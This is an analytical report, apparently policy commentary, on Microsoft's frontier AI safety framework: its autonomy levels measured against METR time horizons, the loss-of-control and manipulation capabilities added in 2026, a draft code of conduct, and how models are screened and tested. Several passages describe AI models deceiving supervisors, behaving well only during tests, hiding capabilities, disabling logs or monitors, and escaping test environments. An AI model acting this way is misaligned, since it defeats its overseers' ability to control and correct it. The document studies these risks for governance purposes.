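Microsoft describes three of the four autonomy levels partly in terms of human work, so readers can compare those three with outside measurements. The best-known measurements come from METR, a research non-profit. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives each model a "50% time horizon", the length of task that METR expects the model to complete with 50% probability. METR measures a task's length by how long a human expert needs to do it, not how long the model takes.

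To calculate a model's horizon, METR first pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. The horizon is the human time at which that chance is 50 percent.

| Microsoft's level | Length of work in the description | Models with a 50% horizon near that length |
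|---|---|---|
| Low | Software tasks of less than an hour | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, about one hour |
| Medium | Software tasks of a few hours | o3, about 110 minutes; GPT-5, about 2 hours 17 minutes |
| High | General tasks of several days | Claude Mythos Preview, at least 16 hours |
| Critical | None given | None |

Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, the same month as the first version of Microsoft's framework, and the model was on the border between low and medium. The figure for OpenAI's o3 comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the measure. METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026. Its 16 hours is two working days, roughly where "multiple days" begins. On this measure, the best models went from the border between low and medium to the edge of high in about fifteen months.

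Going from one hour to 16 takes four doublings, or just under four months each. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, gives a similar pace of one doubling every four months. At that pace, the best models would take about ten months to go from three-hour tasks to 16-hour ones. They could therefore move from the middle of the medium risk level to the start of high between two of Microsoft's yearly discussions.

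However, these numbers aren't enough to rate Mythos Preview as high. The first problem is that Microsoft doesn't specify a success rate. METR reports that on tasks that take between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Microsoft doesn't say whether that counts as being able to "complete" tasks that take a few hours. If Microsoft meant 80 percent reliability, every model's horizon would be shorter.

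The tasks are also narrower than Microsoft's description. Most are in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, while the first half of the description of the high level concerns "generalist" work. METR (2026) found that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which a model has to operate a computer by looking at the screen. If the same ratio held for a model with a 16-hour horizon, its horizon on such tasks would be only 10 to 24 minutes, which is well inside the low level. METR's tasks are more relevant to the second half of the description, about coding, but succeeding half the time falls well short of completing "the vast majority of coding tasks".

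The figures themselves are also uncertain. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it was using. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would change a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. For a 16-hour estimate, that is a range of seven to about 37 hours. The trend is therefore much better evidence than any single model's estimated horizon.

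The trend could still mislead if tasks didn't get steadily harder for AI with each doubling in length. Fithian (2026) tested this on 228 tasks and 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes, so progress in that range was easier than it looked. Outside that range, difficulty rose fairly steadily with each doubling. Microsoft's boundaries all lie above 30 minutes, so the rise from one hour to 16 probably reflects a real gain on these kinds of tasks.

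The gain is less certain to carry over to real jobs. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data on OpenAI's and Google's internal use of AI to argue that models manage much shorter tasks in real research than on benchmarks. He also finds that at 80 percent success, OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than forecasts based on METR's chart implied. If he is right, models may be considerably further from the "generalist" part of Microsoft's high level than one would expect from the 16-hour figure.

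None of the models in the comparison is Microsoft's. The horizons show how quickly the best models approached the levels, but they aren't direct evidence about the models that Microsoft trains.

### How close AI is to the critical level

Measuring tasks in hours of work helps little in assessing the critical level, at which models could take over AI research entirely. METR has since tried to measure this more directly. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) presents its November update, which added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America reports that one task required models to design new tests of AI ability for METR's researchers, who considered none of them useful. Choosing what to test is part of AI research, so a model that can't do it is not close to automating the whole process.

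But AI may be greatly accelerating research without automating all of it. The Indian Express reported that METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic in 2026 and concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, although human researchers were still in control and used the models mainly as assistants. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace. It adds that Anthropic removed from the published report most of the evidence METR considered most useful, so outsiders largely have to trust METR's judgement.

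A model like this would fall short of critical, Microsoft's highest level, which requires full automation. Automated research is worrying mainly because it speeds everything up, and in this case much of the speedup came before full automation. Because Microsoft ties the two together, most of the warning time may already have gone by the time a model reaches the critical level. The high level might catch such a model earlier because of the model's coding ability, but it doesn't mention research speed.

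A company can cross a threshold based on speed before it reaches full automation. Anthropic's policy has such a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who compared METR's findings with Anthropic's policy and thought the company had already crossed that threshold. She presented this as her own reading.

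### The dispute over qualitative thresholds

Microsoft defends its verbal thresholds as flexible "across different models and contexts" while the science of evaluation is young. Its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) says that scientifically valid ways of evaluating generative AI are only beginning to emerge, and that many widely used benchmarks translate poorly to real-world settings and haven't kept up with what AI can do.

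METR's experience supports this defence. If Microsoft had defined high autonomy in February 2025 as a 50% horizon of 20 hours, it would have had to revise the threshold just as models approached it, because by May 2026 METR could no longer measure horizons of that length reliably. The verbal description still applies whichever test is best at the time. Most of the cyber thresholds that the Forum collected are also verbal.

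The main objection is that two competent assessors could give the same model different ratings. For example, a model might have a 16-hour horizon on software tasks but struggle to book a flight on a website. One assessor might rate it high because it completes two-day software projects, corrects its own mistakes, and has done well on some other long tasks. Another might rate it medium because it fails half of the two-day projects and can't be trusted with general work. Both ratings are consistent with the table, but only the medium rating allows Microsoft to release the model with ordinary safeguards.

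This also makes it difficult to hold Microsoft to its promises. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that new laws increasingly treat these documents as a way for outsiders to hold companies accountable. If a regulator thought Microsoft should have rated a model high, Microsoft could usually defend a medium rating using the same text. It could do so without acting in bad faith, because a company that wants to release a product is likely to find the lower rating more convincing, and the wording does little to prevent that.

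Microsoft has some protection against careless ratings. Its evaluators must record their methods, assumptions and doubts, so a second assessor could follow their reasoning. The executives who approve a release must also check that the work was a good-faith attempt to find out what the model can do. Microsoft may have internal scoring guides that settle some of the ambiguities, but it hasn't published any.

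The objection seems to me stronger than the defence, because Microsoft could fix much of the problem without giving up its flexibility.

Microsoft could publish examples of abilities on each side of a boundary, replacing them as tests improve, and state roughly how reliably a model must complete a task for it to count. When a case fits two levels or none, such as the expert with a known pathogen, it could tell assessors to choose the higher level. None of these changes would require a fixed test score, and Microsoft made none of them when it revised the framework in 2026.

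## Capabilities under study, and the two added in 2026

Microsoft did not track loss of control or harmful manipulation during the framework's first year. In the 2025 version, it said only that it was studying other potential risks and assessing how severe and likely they were. It added both capabilities in February 2026, but tracking them involves less than tracking the original three.

### Capabilities that Microsoft doesn't track

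In 2025, the framework had no test for a model's ability to persuade people, no levels for rating that ability and no related condition for release. A model that did well on general benchmarks would have gone on to a deeper assessment, but this covered only weapons, cyberattack and autonomy. If the model rated low or medium on those three, Microsoft could have released it under the ordinary rules of its Responsible AI programme, even if testers had found it extraordinarily persuasive.

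Any capability outside the current five is in the same position. In the 2026 version, Microsoft promises to pause development and deployment if it finds "a risk we cannot sufficiently mitigate". That promise probably covers only the tracked capabilities, even though it doesn't mention them, because Microsoft says before it gets to testing and safeguards that the rest of the document concerns those capabilities. The extra protection against theft of a model's weights also depends on a high or critical rating for a tracked capability, so the framework wouldn't require Microsoft to guard a model with some other dangerous skill any better than the other models it screens.

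The Responsible AI programme covers the remaining risks, and it may well be better suited to harms that depend on how people use a model. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026), a planned use gets a special review if it could seriously affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause significant physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. One of Microsoft's examples is a system that prioritizes access to healthcare, so reviewers would examine any software Microsoft was building to decide which hospital patients to treat first, even though bias isn't on the framework's list. But they would review one use at a time, and a biased model is most dangerous when many hospitals rely on it at once.

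### How Microsoft studies emerging risks

Microsoft started an Emerging Technologies programme in 2025 to examine new AI abilities that its formal policies may not cover yet. Its examples are memory that lasts between conversations and agents that operate a computer much as a person would. The programme's staff give product teams early guidance, which can later shape requirements in the Responsible AI Standard, the company's internal rulebook. Microsoft has rebuilt the Standard so that it can more quickly add requirements for particular situations, such as frontier models or agents. The framework has no similar advisory stage between studying a capability and tracking it.

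Some of this work is closely related to the two new capabilities. Microsoft's Sensitive Interactions Policy covers open-ended conversations with systems that remember their users and adapt to them. Teams must use techniques that prevent a system from behaving like a person and set boundaries that help users avoid emotional entanglement, with stronger safeguards for young people. Someone who treats a chatbot as a close friend is probably easier to manipulate, so the policy should reduce that risk. It would do little against a propaganda campaign whose targets never knowingly talk to a chatbot.

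Microsoft developed new methods of threat modelling for agents, which means working out in advance how someone could attack an agent or how it could fail. Engineers look for ways that agents could misuse their tools, acquire permissions they shouldn't have, or interfere with one another, and ways that false information could be planted in an agent's memory. More than 3,000 engineers attended workshops on these methods. Microsoft has also built controls that let administrators block an agent or require a person's approval before a sensitive action.

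Most of these measures control the system around a model. They are useful whichever model is inside, but they don't show whether a particular model could get past them, and a rating for loss of control would have to establish that. Microsoft also worked with eight outside firms and government institutes that specialize in severe risks. It gives biological, chemical and cyber weapons as examples of their expertise, all of which the original list covers.

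### Loss of control

Microsoft defines loss of control as a model's ability to undermine effective human control "through adaptive, deceptive, or self-reinforcing mechanisms", so that once deployed it can no longer "be reliably directed, modified, or shut down".

Microsoft doesn't explain the three kinds of mechanism. "Adaptive" could plausibly describe a model that changes its behaviour to get around each new restriction, and "deceptive" a model that misleads its supervisors, for example by behaving well only during tests. "Self-reinforcing" could describe a process in which each step makes the next easier, as when an agent uses one stolen password to get several more.

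Advanced autonomy concerns how much work a model can do without help, while loss of control concerns whether people can still stop or redirect it. An agent that spends a week rebuilding a company's accounting software, but stops halfway through when a manager tells it to, is highly autonomous and fully under control. An agent that can barely finish an hour's work is still a control problem if it switches off the logs its supervisors rely on. The two are connected, because a model that can't plan more than a few steps ahead will rarely outwit a competent security team. But an autonomy rating can't replace a control rating, because it doesn't measure what the model does when someone tries to stop it.

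The words "when deployed" leave a gap in the definition. If a model broke out of a test environment and into another company's network, that would be an obvious loss of control, but the framework's definition, read strictly, wouldn't cover it because the model hadn't been deployed. Microsoft's transparency report says that agents can increase the risk of losing effective control, and that this makes safeguards more important throughout a model's life, "including during pre-deployment testing".

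A bigger difficulty is that Microsoft defines the capability only by what a model is able to do. That makes sense for weapons, where the attacker supplies the bad intention, but with loss of control the model itself has to do the undermining. A model that is good at programming could probably disable a monitoring tool, but whether it would depends on its training and the situation. Assessors who rated ability alone might have to rate every strong coding model high, while rating observed behaviour could miss a model that behaves well only when someone is watching.

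This also makes testing harder. Microsoft's testers try to draw out a model's full abilities with better prompts, extra tools and further training. These techniques work well when a model fails because nobody asked it in the right way, but are less dependable if the model is concealing what it can do. In November, Microsoft (2026) announced an AI Transparency Initiative with more than 40 organisations and said that existing controls can't show what happens inside models or "independently verify their accounts of their own behavior". Microsoft was talking about agents in its customers' businesses, but a tester who relies on a model's own explanation of its actions has the same problem.

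### Harmful manipulation

Microsoft defines harmful manipulation as a model's ability to "strategically distort human behavior or beliefs at scale". The word "distort" distinguishes manipulation from ordinary persuasion. A chatbot that convinces a million people to get vaccinated by answering their questions accurately changes beliefs at scale, but presumably doesn't distort them. It would distort their beliefs if it invented an epidemic to get the same result. Many real campaigns would be harder to classify because they use true but carefully selected facts and reach people when they are frightened or angry.

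Microsoft defines the weapons and cyberattack capabilities as help to "an actor", but its definition of manipulation doesn't mention an attacker. It therefore covers both a government that uses a model for propaganda and a model that manipulates people for its own purposes. The second case overlaps with loss of control, because a model could escape supervision by deceiving its supervisor.

Microsoft doesn't mention uplift here either. Governments and advertisers were distorting beliefs on a large scale long before chatbots existed, so a useful risk level would have to specify how much a model adds to that distortion.

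"At scale" also seems to exclude cases with a single, well-chosen victim. A model that talked one engineer into switching off a power station's safety system could do far more damage than one that nudged a million shoppers towards a worse product.

### No risk levels for either

The framework's appendix has a short statement for loss of control and another for harmful manipulation, rather than a table of risk levels for each. The wording of the two is almost identical. In both, Microsoft says it is researching how to evaluate models for these risks before deployment and how to set "appropriate risk acceptance criteria", meaning the conditions under which it would tolerate the remaining risk and go ahead. In the statement on manipulation, Microsoft also says that it forbids harmful uses of its services, and links to its code of conduct for enterprise customers.

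The appendix is inconsistent with the main text, where Microsoft says it uses the appendix's thresholds to rate each model low, medium, high or critical "for each tracked high-risk capability". The executives who approve a release are supposed to receive a recommendation that explains why the risk is now low or medium. Nobody can make that case for loss of control or manipulation, because the appendix doesn't describe low or medium risk for either. Microsoft doesn't say whether assessors would leave both out of the recommendation or improvise a rating.

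Listing the two capabilities still has some practical effect. Microsoft promises risk modelling for every tracked capability, so its staff should now be working out how a loss of control or a manipulation campaign might happen. Microsoft also intends to make its first screening test all five capabilities more directly as evaluations improve.

For now, that screening could miss a manipulative model, because persuasion isn't one of the six general abilities it covers. A model that was excellent at persuasion but mediocre at mathematics and programming might never reach the deeper assessment.

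### Why Microsoft added them

According to the change log, Microsoft updated the framework in 2026 following the EU's code of practice, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and New York's RAISE Act. Microsoft doesn't say which of these led to which change, but the EU code is enough to explain both additions.

The EU's AI Act has special obligations for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category for the most advanced ones. Companies can use the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* to show that they meet these obligations. Under its safety and security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), companies must always assess four specified risks and look for others, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

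| Specified risk in the EU code | Microsoft's tracked capability | On the 2025 list? | Risk levels in the 2026 version? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN threats | CBRN weapons | Yes | Yes |
| Cyber offence | Offensive cyberoperations | Yes | Yes |
| Loss of control | Loss of control | No | No |
| Harmful manipulation | Harmful manipulation | No | No |
| None | Advanced autonomy | Yes | Yes |

Microsoft added exactly the two specified risks that were missing from its list, and it used the code's names for them. The timing is also consistent with the code having influenced the change. Kroet (2025) reported on 1 August 2025 that Microsoft was among the first 26 companies to sign the code, and the European Commission lists Microsoft as a signatory. Microsoft published the revised framework six months later.

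Other parts of the revision also resemble the code. The code (Samwald et al.) requires signatories to include a change log in each updated framework that explains how and why it changed, and to reassess the framework at least every 12 months once a model is on the market. It also requires open-ended testing and risk modelling, and lists literature reviews, incident data and expert interviews as possible ways to gather information about a risk. Microsoft's 2026 version has an equivalent for each of these.

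Microsoft says in its transparency report that it updated the framework partly because of regulation and partly because of feedback from people inside and outside the company. It also says that the changes "do not reflect shifts in operational policy", which is odd given that the revision added two capabilities to the list. Microsoft's staff may already have been examining models for both, in which case the 2025 version understated what the company was doing. Otherwise, adding them must have changed little about the company's daily work. But Microsoft also cites the update in the report as an example of how it became better prepared to assess and manage emerging risks, which suggests that something did change.

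### What the EU code requires for the two new capabilities

According to the European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), a company that signs the code signals its intention to follow it, and the Commission then focuses on checking whether the company does. Following the code is not conclusive proof that a company has complied with the AI Act.

Under the code, signatories must define "systemic risk tiers" for each risk, which serve much the same purpose as Microsoft's levels. Samwald and colleagues say the tiers must be measurable, describe what models can do, and include at least one tier that the company's model hasn't reached. Companies may also consider a model's propensities, meaning what it tends to do. That would help with loss of control, where ability alone is a poor guide to the risk.

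A company may use other criteria for risks that don't suit tiers, but not for the four specified risks, so Microsoft couldn't use this exception for loss of control or manipulation. Signatories can't ignore a risk because the evidence is poor, since they recognise that the precautionary principle is particularly important when scientific data doesn't yet allow a complete assessment. They must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached.

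Under these rules, a company must estimate how probable and how severe each risk is, but the estimate can be as rough as "moderate" or "critical". Verbal levels like those Microsoft already uses might therefore be acceptable, although a regulator could question whether they are measurable.

The missing levels don't necessarily put Microsoft in breach of the code. The safety chapter applies only to companies that provide models with systemic risk, and the framework has to be ready two weeks before such a model goes on the market. Microsoft may not have had one in February 2026. It published documents under the code's transparency chapter for its image generator MAI-Image-1, but that chapter covers a much wider class of models. Signatories also give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy of their framework, which could contain more than the public version. If Microsoft wants to rely on the code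 for a model with systemic risk, however, it will need tiers for both capabilities, which the published text lacks.

### Listing a capability without thresholds

A bad threshold can be worse than none, because people will assume that any model below it is safe. If Microsoft had defined high-risk manipulation as winning 60 percent of online debates, a model that lost most debates but was very good at befriending lonely people would have passed. Microsoft's admission that the tests aren't ready is more candid than made-up levels would have been, and listing the capability anyway means that somebody has to start working on it.

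On the other hand, Microsoft can't break a commitment that has no conditions. If it released a model with ordinary safeguards and the model turned out to help amateurs make a known nerve agent, an outsider could cite the weapons table to argue that Microsoft had broken its word. Nobody could make that argument about manipulation, however well a model manipulated people. The research also has no deadline, so Microsoft could publish the same two statements again in February 2027 and still have done everything it promised. Anyone who reads only the main list of five capabilities will reasonably assume that a model has to pass five tests before release.

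Other companies have written thresholds for these risks. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has a level for manipulation, which a model reaches if someone could misuse it to change people's beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in particular high-stakes situations, and severe harm could reasonably be expected to follow. This handles the engineer at the power station better than Microsoft's definition does, because manipulating one person can be enough if the harm is severe. The threshold is still imprecise, because assessors have to decide how large a change is substantial and which situations are high-stakes, and competent people could easily disagree. The framework also has thresholds for misalignment, so Google DeepMind evidently thinks it possible to write them for something close to loss of control.

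OpenAI's 2026 risk tiers come closer to something outsiders could check, at least for CBRN weapons, where one tier uses the fixed 2021 baseline. Microsoft could use a fixed baseline for manipulation too. In a trial, some people would spend 20 minutes talking to a model that argues for a false claim, while others read the best human-written case for it. Researchers could then compare how many in each group changed their minds, and how many still believed the claim a month later. They would have to tell everyone the truth afterwards. Someone would still have to decide how big a difference makes a model high risk, and people in a paid trial may not behave as they would before an election.

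Nobody seems to have a precise threshold for manipulation, but Microsoft accepts imprecise ones elsewhere, describing high-risk cyberattacks with phrases such as "meaningful uplift" and "highly disruptive". Its defence of verbal thresholds would also justify a rough table for manipulation, so immature science is a weak reason for having none. Until it has a table, Microsoft could set a date for publishing one and promise to treat a model that shows clear signs of either capability as high risk until its assessors have good evidence that it isn't.

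### The draft code of conduct

Microsoft is more specific about both dangers in its draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, which covers how its own models behave and which Microsoft AI released for consultation in September 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026), the draft forbids models from helping with harmful manipulation at scale, offensive cyberoperations, or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Customers can adjust much of a model's behaviour, but they can't override the code's "Absolute Constraints" or "Human Control Requirements".

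The Human Control Requirements cover much of what the framework calls loss of control. A model must respect any attempt to interrupt, correct or shut it down. It must not set its own goals, give itself more access, get around restrictions in its environment, hide traces of its actions from human auditors, or keep working after its authorization expires.

The draft therefore has rules against four of the five tracked capabilities. It has none against advanced autonomy, which is unsurprising because Microsoft sells agents, but the Human Control Requirements limit what an autonomous model may do. InfoCom's *Η Microsoft δημοσιεύει κώδικα για ανθρώπινη εποπτεία στα μοντέλα AI* (2026), a Greek report on the draft, says Microsoft accepts that it may have to give up some generality, autonomy or capability to keep its models under control.

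Tests for these rules are much easier to think of than tests for the framework's definition of loss of control. A tester could tell an agent to stop halfway through a job, or leave a password where the agent will find it, and see what it does. Microsoft is preparing evaluations of 15 basic behaviours, which it breaks down into smaller traits that it can score. InfoCom describes one scenario in which a system has to stop a file transfer without deciding on its own to undo the steps it has completed. The examples in the draft's appendix are artificial conversations that Microsoft generated with one of its models, MAI-Thinking-1. Such conversations can show how a model responds to an instruction, but they are weaker evidence of what an agent would do with real access to a company's files.

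The draft also requires a model's chain of thought, and its communication with other AI systems, to stay within what people can easily understand. The rule is meant to let researchers or automated systems monitor how the model works. Microsoft had deleted its example of chain-of-thought monitoring from the framework seven months earlier.

Rules for behaviour can't replace the missing risk levels, because a model that Microsoft has trained not to manipulate people may still be very good at it. Someone who stole the model's weights could undo that training and keep the skill. The ban on manipulation "at scale" is also hard to apply within a single conversation, which is usually all a model has access to. Nothing in that conversation may show that the letter the model is writing to a voter is one of a million. Microsoft would have to detect the campaign by monitoring many conversations together.

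The draft doesn't affect any current product, since Microsoft says it hasn't yet trained its models on the code. The company intends the 37-page document to guide development in 2027 and beyond, Revell (2026) reported in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*. Microsoft asked the public where the wording is "too loose to evaluate" and how the code should deal with several agents working together, according to ITPro's *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*. The six-week consultation was due to end in late October, and a revised version was due towards the end of the year. Microsoft does not appear to have published one by mid-November.

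## How models are screened and rated

Microsoft rates a model's risk only after screening it. A hypothetical general-purpose model that Microsoft develops from scratch might have 100 billion active parameters (the learned numbers it uses for each piece of text) and train on 40 trillion tokens (word fragments). Developers often estimate training computation as six operations per active parameter per token, which comes to 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP for this model.

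### Which models Microsoft screens

In the 2025 version, Microsoft promised to screen a model if a team was optimising it for frontier capabilities, if Microsoft otherwise expected that it might have them, or if its pre-training took more than 10^26 FLOP. The hypothetical model is well below that figure, so whether it was screened would have depended on what its makers wanted and expected. A footnote defined frontier capabilities as a significant jump beyond the best existing models in one general ability, or better performance than those models in most general abilities. A team that only wanted to match a competitor at lower cost could therefore have truthfully said that it wasn't aiming for frontier capabilities.

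The 2026 version has a legal test instead. Microsoft now screens any model that is "in scope for frontier model requirements under applicable laws", and gives the EU's AI Act, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and New York's RAISE Act as examples. (Models that Microsoft fine-tunes heavily have a trigger of their own.)

The AI Act's nearest equivalent to a frontier model is a general-purpose model with systemic risk. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", and so belongs in this category, if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP in total. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* explains that the total includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. A model below this threshold can also qualify if benchmarks or other technical evidence show such capabilities, or if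 the Commission designates it.

California's threshold is ten times higher. Its act, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers foundation models (those with broad training data, general output and many possible uses) that took more than 10^26 operations to train. New York originally also required compute costs above $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026). The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), uses California's definition instead. New York's amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026).

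| | Threshold | What counts towards it | Other ways for a model to qualify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's 2025 version | 10^26 | Pre-training only | Microsoft aims for frontier capabilities or expects them |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | All training computation | Evidence of high-impact capabilities; designation by the Commission |
| California's act | 10^26 | Original training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes | None |
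| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 | The same as in California | None |

The change mainly adds models between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP that nobody at Microsoft expected to reach the frontier. The hypothetical model is in this range, so Microsoft now has to screen it whatever its makers intended. More of the training also counts toward the legal limits than counted toward Microsoft's. A model that took 9 × 10^25 FLOP to pre-train and another 2 × 10^25 in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) was under Microsoft's old limit but is over all three legal ones. Counting the later stages makes sense, because pre-training computation has become a poorer guide to ability. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission, attributes this partly to techniques that let a model compute for longer before it answers.

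Some small, fast models may also come into scope, although Microsoft says the screening is meant to leave out models built for speed and efficiency. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the Commission counts the original model's computation when it decides whether a compressed copy is a general-purpose model. If the Commission does the same for systemic risk, Microsoft would also have to screen a compressed copy of the hypothetical model.

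However, the change may leave out models below 10^25 FLOP that a team is trying to push to the frontier. In 2025, the team's aim was enough reason to screen such a model from the start. Now Microsoft can wait until the model counts as having high-impact capabilities under EU law, which may not be clear until most of the training is over. A model aimed at the frontier could easily fall below 10^25 FLOP. Applying the six-operations rule to the figures in Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) gives about 7 × 10^24 FLOP for the company's own reasoning model before reinforcement learning, which is under the EU threshold.

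A compute threshold has the advantage that a third party, such as the company that supplies the computers, can potentially verify how much computation a developer used, as Erben and colleagues point out. Nobody outside Microsoft can verify what a team expected of its model. But Microsoft could have added the legal test and kept the old triggers, since a model in scope for several reasons still needs only one screening.

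Microsoft has also given legislators control over which models it screens. The EU's threshold "should be adjusted over time", according to the European Commission's *Recital 111*, and California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the state's definitions every year, starting by January 2027. Erben and colleagues recommend using compute thresholds to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. If the EU raised its threshold to do that, the hypothetical model could drop out of Microsoft's screening without becoming any safer, even if Microsoft left its framework unchanged. Stricter laws, including new ones, would bring more models into screening, because the framework names the three acts only as examples.

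### The first screening

Once a model is in scope, Microsoft runs it through benchmarks for six abilities that it calls precursors to the tracked capabilities:

- general reasoning
- scientific and mathematical reasoning
- long-context reasoning, which means working with very long texts
- spatial understanding and awareness
- autonomy, planning and tool use
- advanced software engineering

The reasoning is that dangerous abilities depend on general ones. A model that can't follow a chemistry paper or keep track of a ten-step plan is unlikely to guide an amateur through making a nerve agent, and testing it for that would waste specialists' time. This argument holds only if general ability is necessary for the dangerous one. If the two were only strongly correlated, a few dangerous models would still do badly in the screening and not be tested further.

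Microsoft chooses benchmarks by three rules, which it didn't change in 2026. The best models should typically score below 70 percent, because a test on which every model scores 95 percent can't show which ones have improved. The benchmark must measure an advanced ability, such as mathematical reasoning, rather than an application, such as predicting financial markets. It also needs enough questions to keep scores fairly stable, because a model may answer the same question differently each time. If a model has an even chance of answering each of 30 questions correctly, its score will typically swing by about nine percentage points from one run to the next. With 1,000 questions, the swing is under two points.

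Microsoft runs this screening during pre-training, after pre-training, after post-training (when developers teach a model to reason, follow instructions and use tools) and before deployment. It then repeats the screening at least every six months to account for further fine-tuning and better tools. The 2026 version added the check after post-training. Models can gain much of their reasoning ability during post-training, although the check before deployment should have caught the same gains a little later.

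The screening is weakest for specialised models. A model trained mostly on genetic sequences may be good at suggesting changes to a virus but poor at programming and long documents, and it would probably do badly on most of the six abilities. It might not be screened at all, because the American laws apply only to models with broad training data and general output, and the EU threshold is for general-purpose models. The Responsible AI programme would still cover it.

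Benchmarks also quickly become too easy. Microsoft AI reports that MAI-Thinking-1 scored 97.0 percent on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and 87.7 percent on LiveCodeBench v6, a set of programming problems. Both tests probably no longer satisfy the 70 percent rule. Microsoft can switch to harder benchmarks, but new ones have few past scores for comparison, which makes it difficult to tell an ordinary improvement from a significant jump. Microsoft doesn't name the benchmarks it uses.

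Microsoft kept the same six abilities when it added loss of control and harmful manipulation to its list. One of them, autonomy, planning and tool use, gives some warning of loss of control, but two models could score the same on the benchmarks even if one obeys its supervisors and the other deceives them. None of the six closely matches persuasion.

A more basic problem is that the screening compares a model with its competitors, but a model's danger doesn't depend on its rank. Under the 2025 definition, a model that equalled the best in the world on all six abilities did not have frontier capabilities, so it didn't need a deeper assessment. If the best models could already help an amateur make a weapon, a Microsoft model that equalled them could probably do so too. If the competing models are free to download, Microsoft could fairly reply that one more adds little to what attackers can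 already get. That reply doesn't hold if their developers have restricted access to them or trained them to refuse such requests.

Microsoft still sends "any model demonstrating frontier capabilities" to the deeper assessment, but the 2026 version no longer defines the phrase. The definition was a footnote to the old triggers, so it may have disappeared with them. Microsoft's assessors could now decide that matching the best models is enough to qualify, which would be an improvement. They could also set a higher threshold than before without anyone outside the company knowing.

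### The deeper assessment

If the hypothetical model is clearly ahead of its competitors in software engineering, Microsoft tests whether it has any of the tracked capabilities at a high or critical level. It does this through adversarial testing and what the company calls systematic measurement.

A poor result may only mean that the testers didn't try hard enough, so Microsoft also requires *elicitation*, the effort to draw out a model's full abilities. Testers may use better prompts, tools and further training, or have several copies of the model work together. The number of attempts also matters. A model that breaks into a practice system in 5 percent of attempts looks weak on a single try, but an attacker who can let it try 50 times has about a 92 percent chance of at least one success, assuming that the attempts are independent.

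Microsoft says the resources used for elicitation should be "extrapolated out" to those of the attackers it worries about. A government might spend years and millions of dollars adapting a stolen model. Microsoft's testers can't do that before every release, so they have to estimate how much further such an attacker would get. Microsoft doesn't explain how they make this estimate, and the estimate could easily determine whether a model is rated medium or high.

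Outside experts have a somewhat firmer role than before. In 2025, Microsoft said that evaluations would involve qualified outside experts "as appropriate". It now says that it engages them in ways that suit the model's risk profile, and that staff independent of the development team decide when to do so. Some outside experts can test the model, while others only review Microsoft's own tests. A reviewer can spot a badly designed experiment, but is less likely to discover an ability that nobody tested for. Microsoft promises to disclose the outside experts' role "where applicable". California's act requires large developers of frontier models to publish the extent of outsiders' involvement whenever they release a new frontier model.

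The last part is a holistic risk assessment, in which Microsoft considers the model's safeguards and the institutions that might stop an attack. In the 2025 version, these factors and the test results "then inform" the rating. In the 2026 version, they "may also inform" it, which seems to make the wider assessment optional.

Microsoft counts "potential system-level mitigations", such as a filter that checks a product's answers, when it sets the *pre-mitigation* score. This is odd, because that score is supposed to measure the risk before Microsoft adds protection. Security depends on the score, so if a planned filter lowers the hypothetical model's score from high to medium, the model's weights will get weaker protection against theft, even though a thief would get the weights without the filter. Microsoft could avoid this by leaving safeguards out until the second rating.

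### The moving baseline

The holistic assessment also covers a model's uplift over existing tools, including open-weights models. In a hypothetical trial, people with no training complete 20 percent of the steps in a laboratory procedure with existing tools and 50 percent with Microsoft's model, an uplift of 30 percentage points. A year later, a new open-weights model lets them complete 45 percent, so the same Microsoft model adds only five points. An assessor could reasonably have rated it high the first time and medium the second, even though its own performance had not changed.

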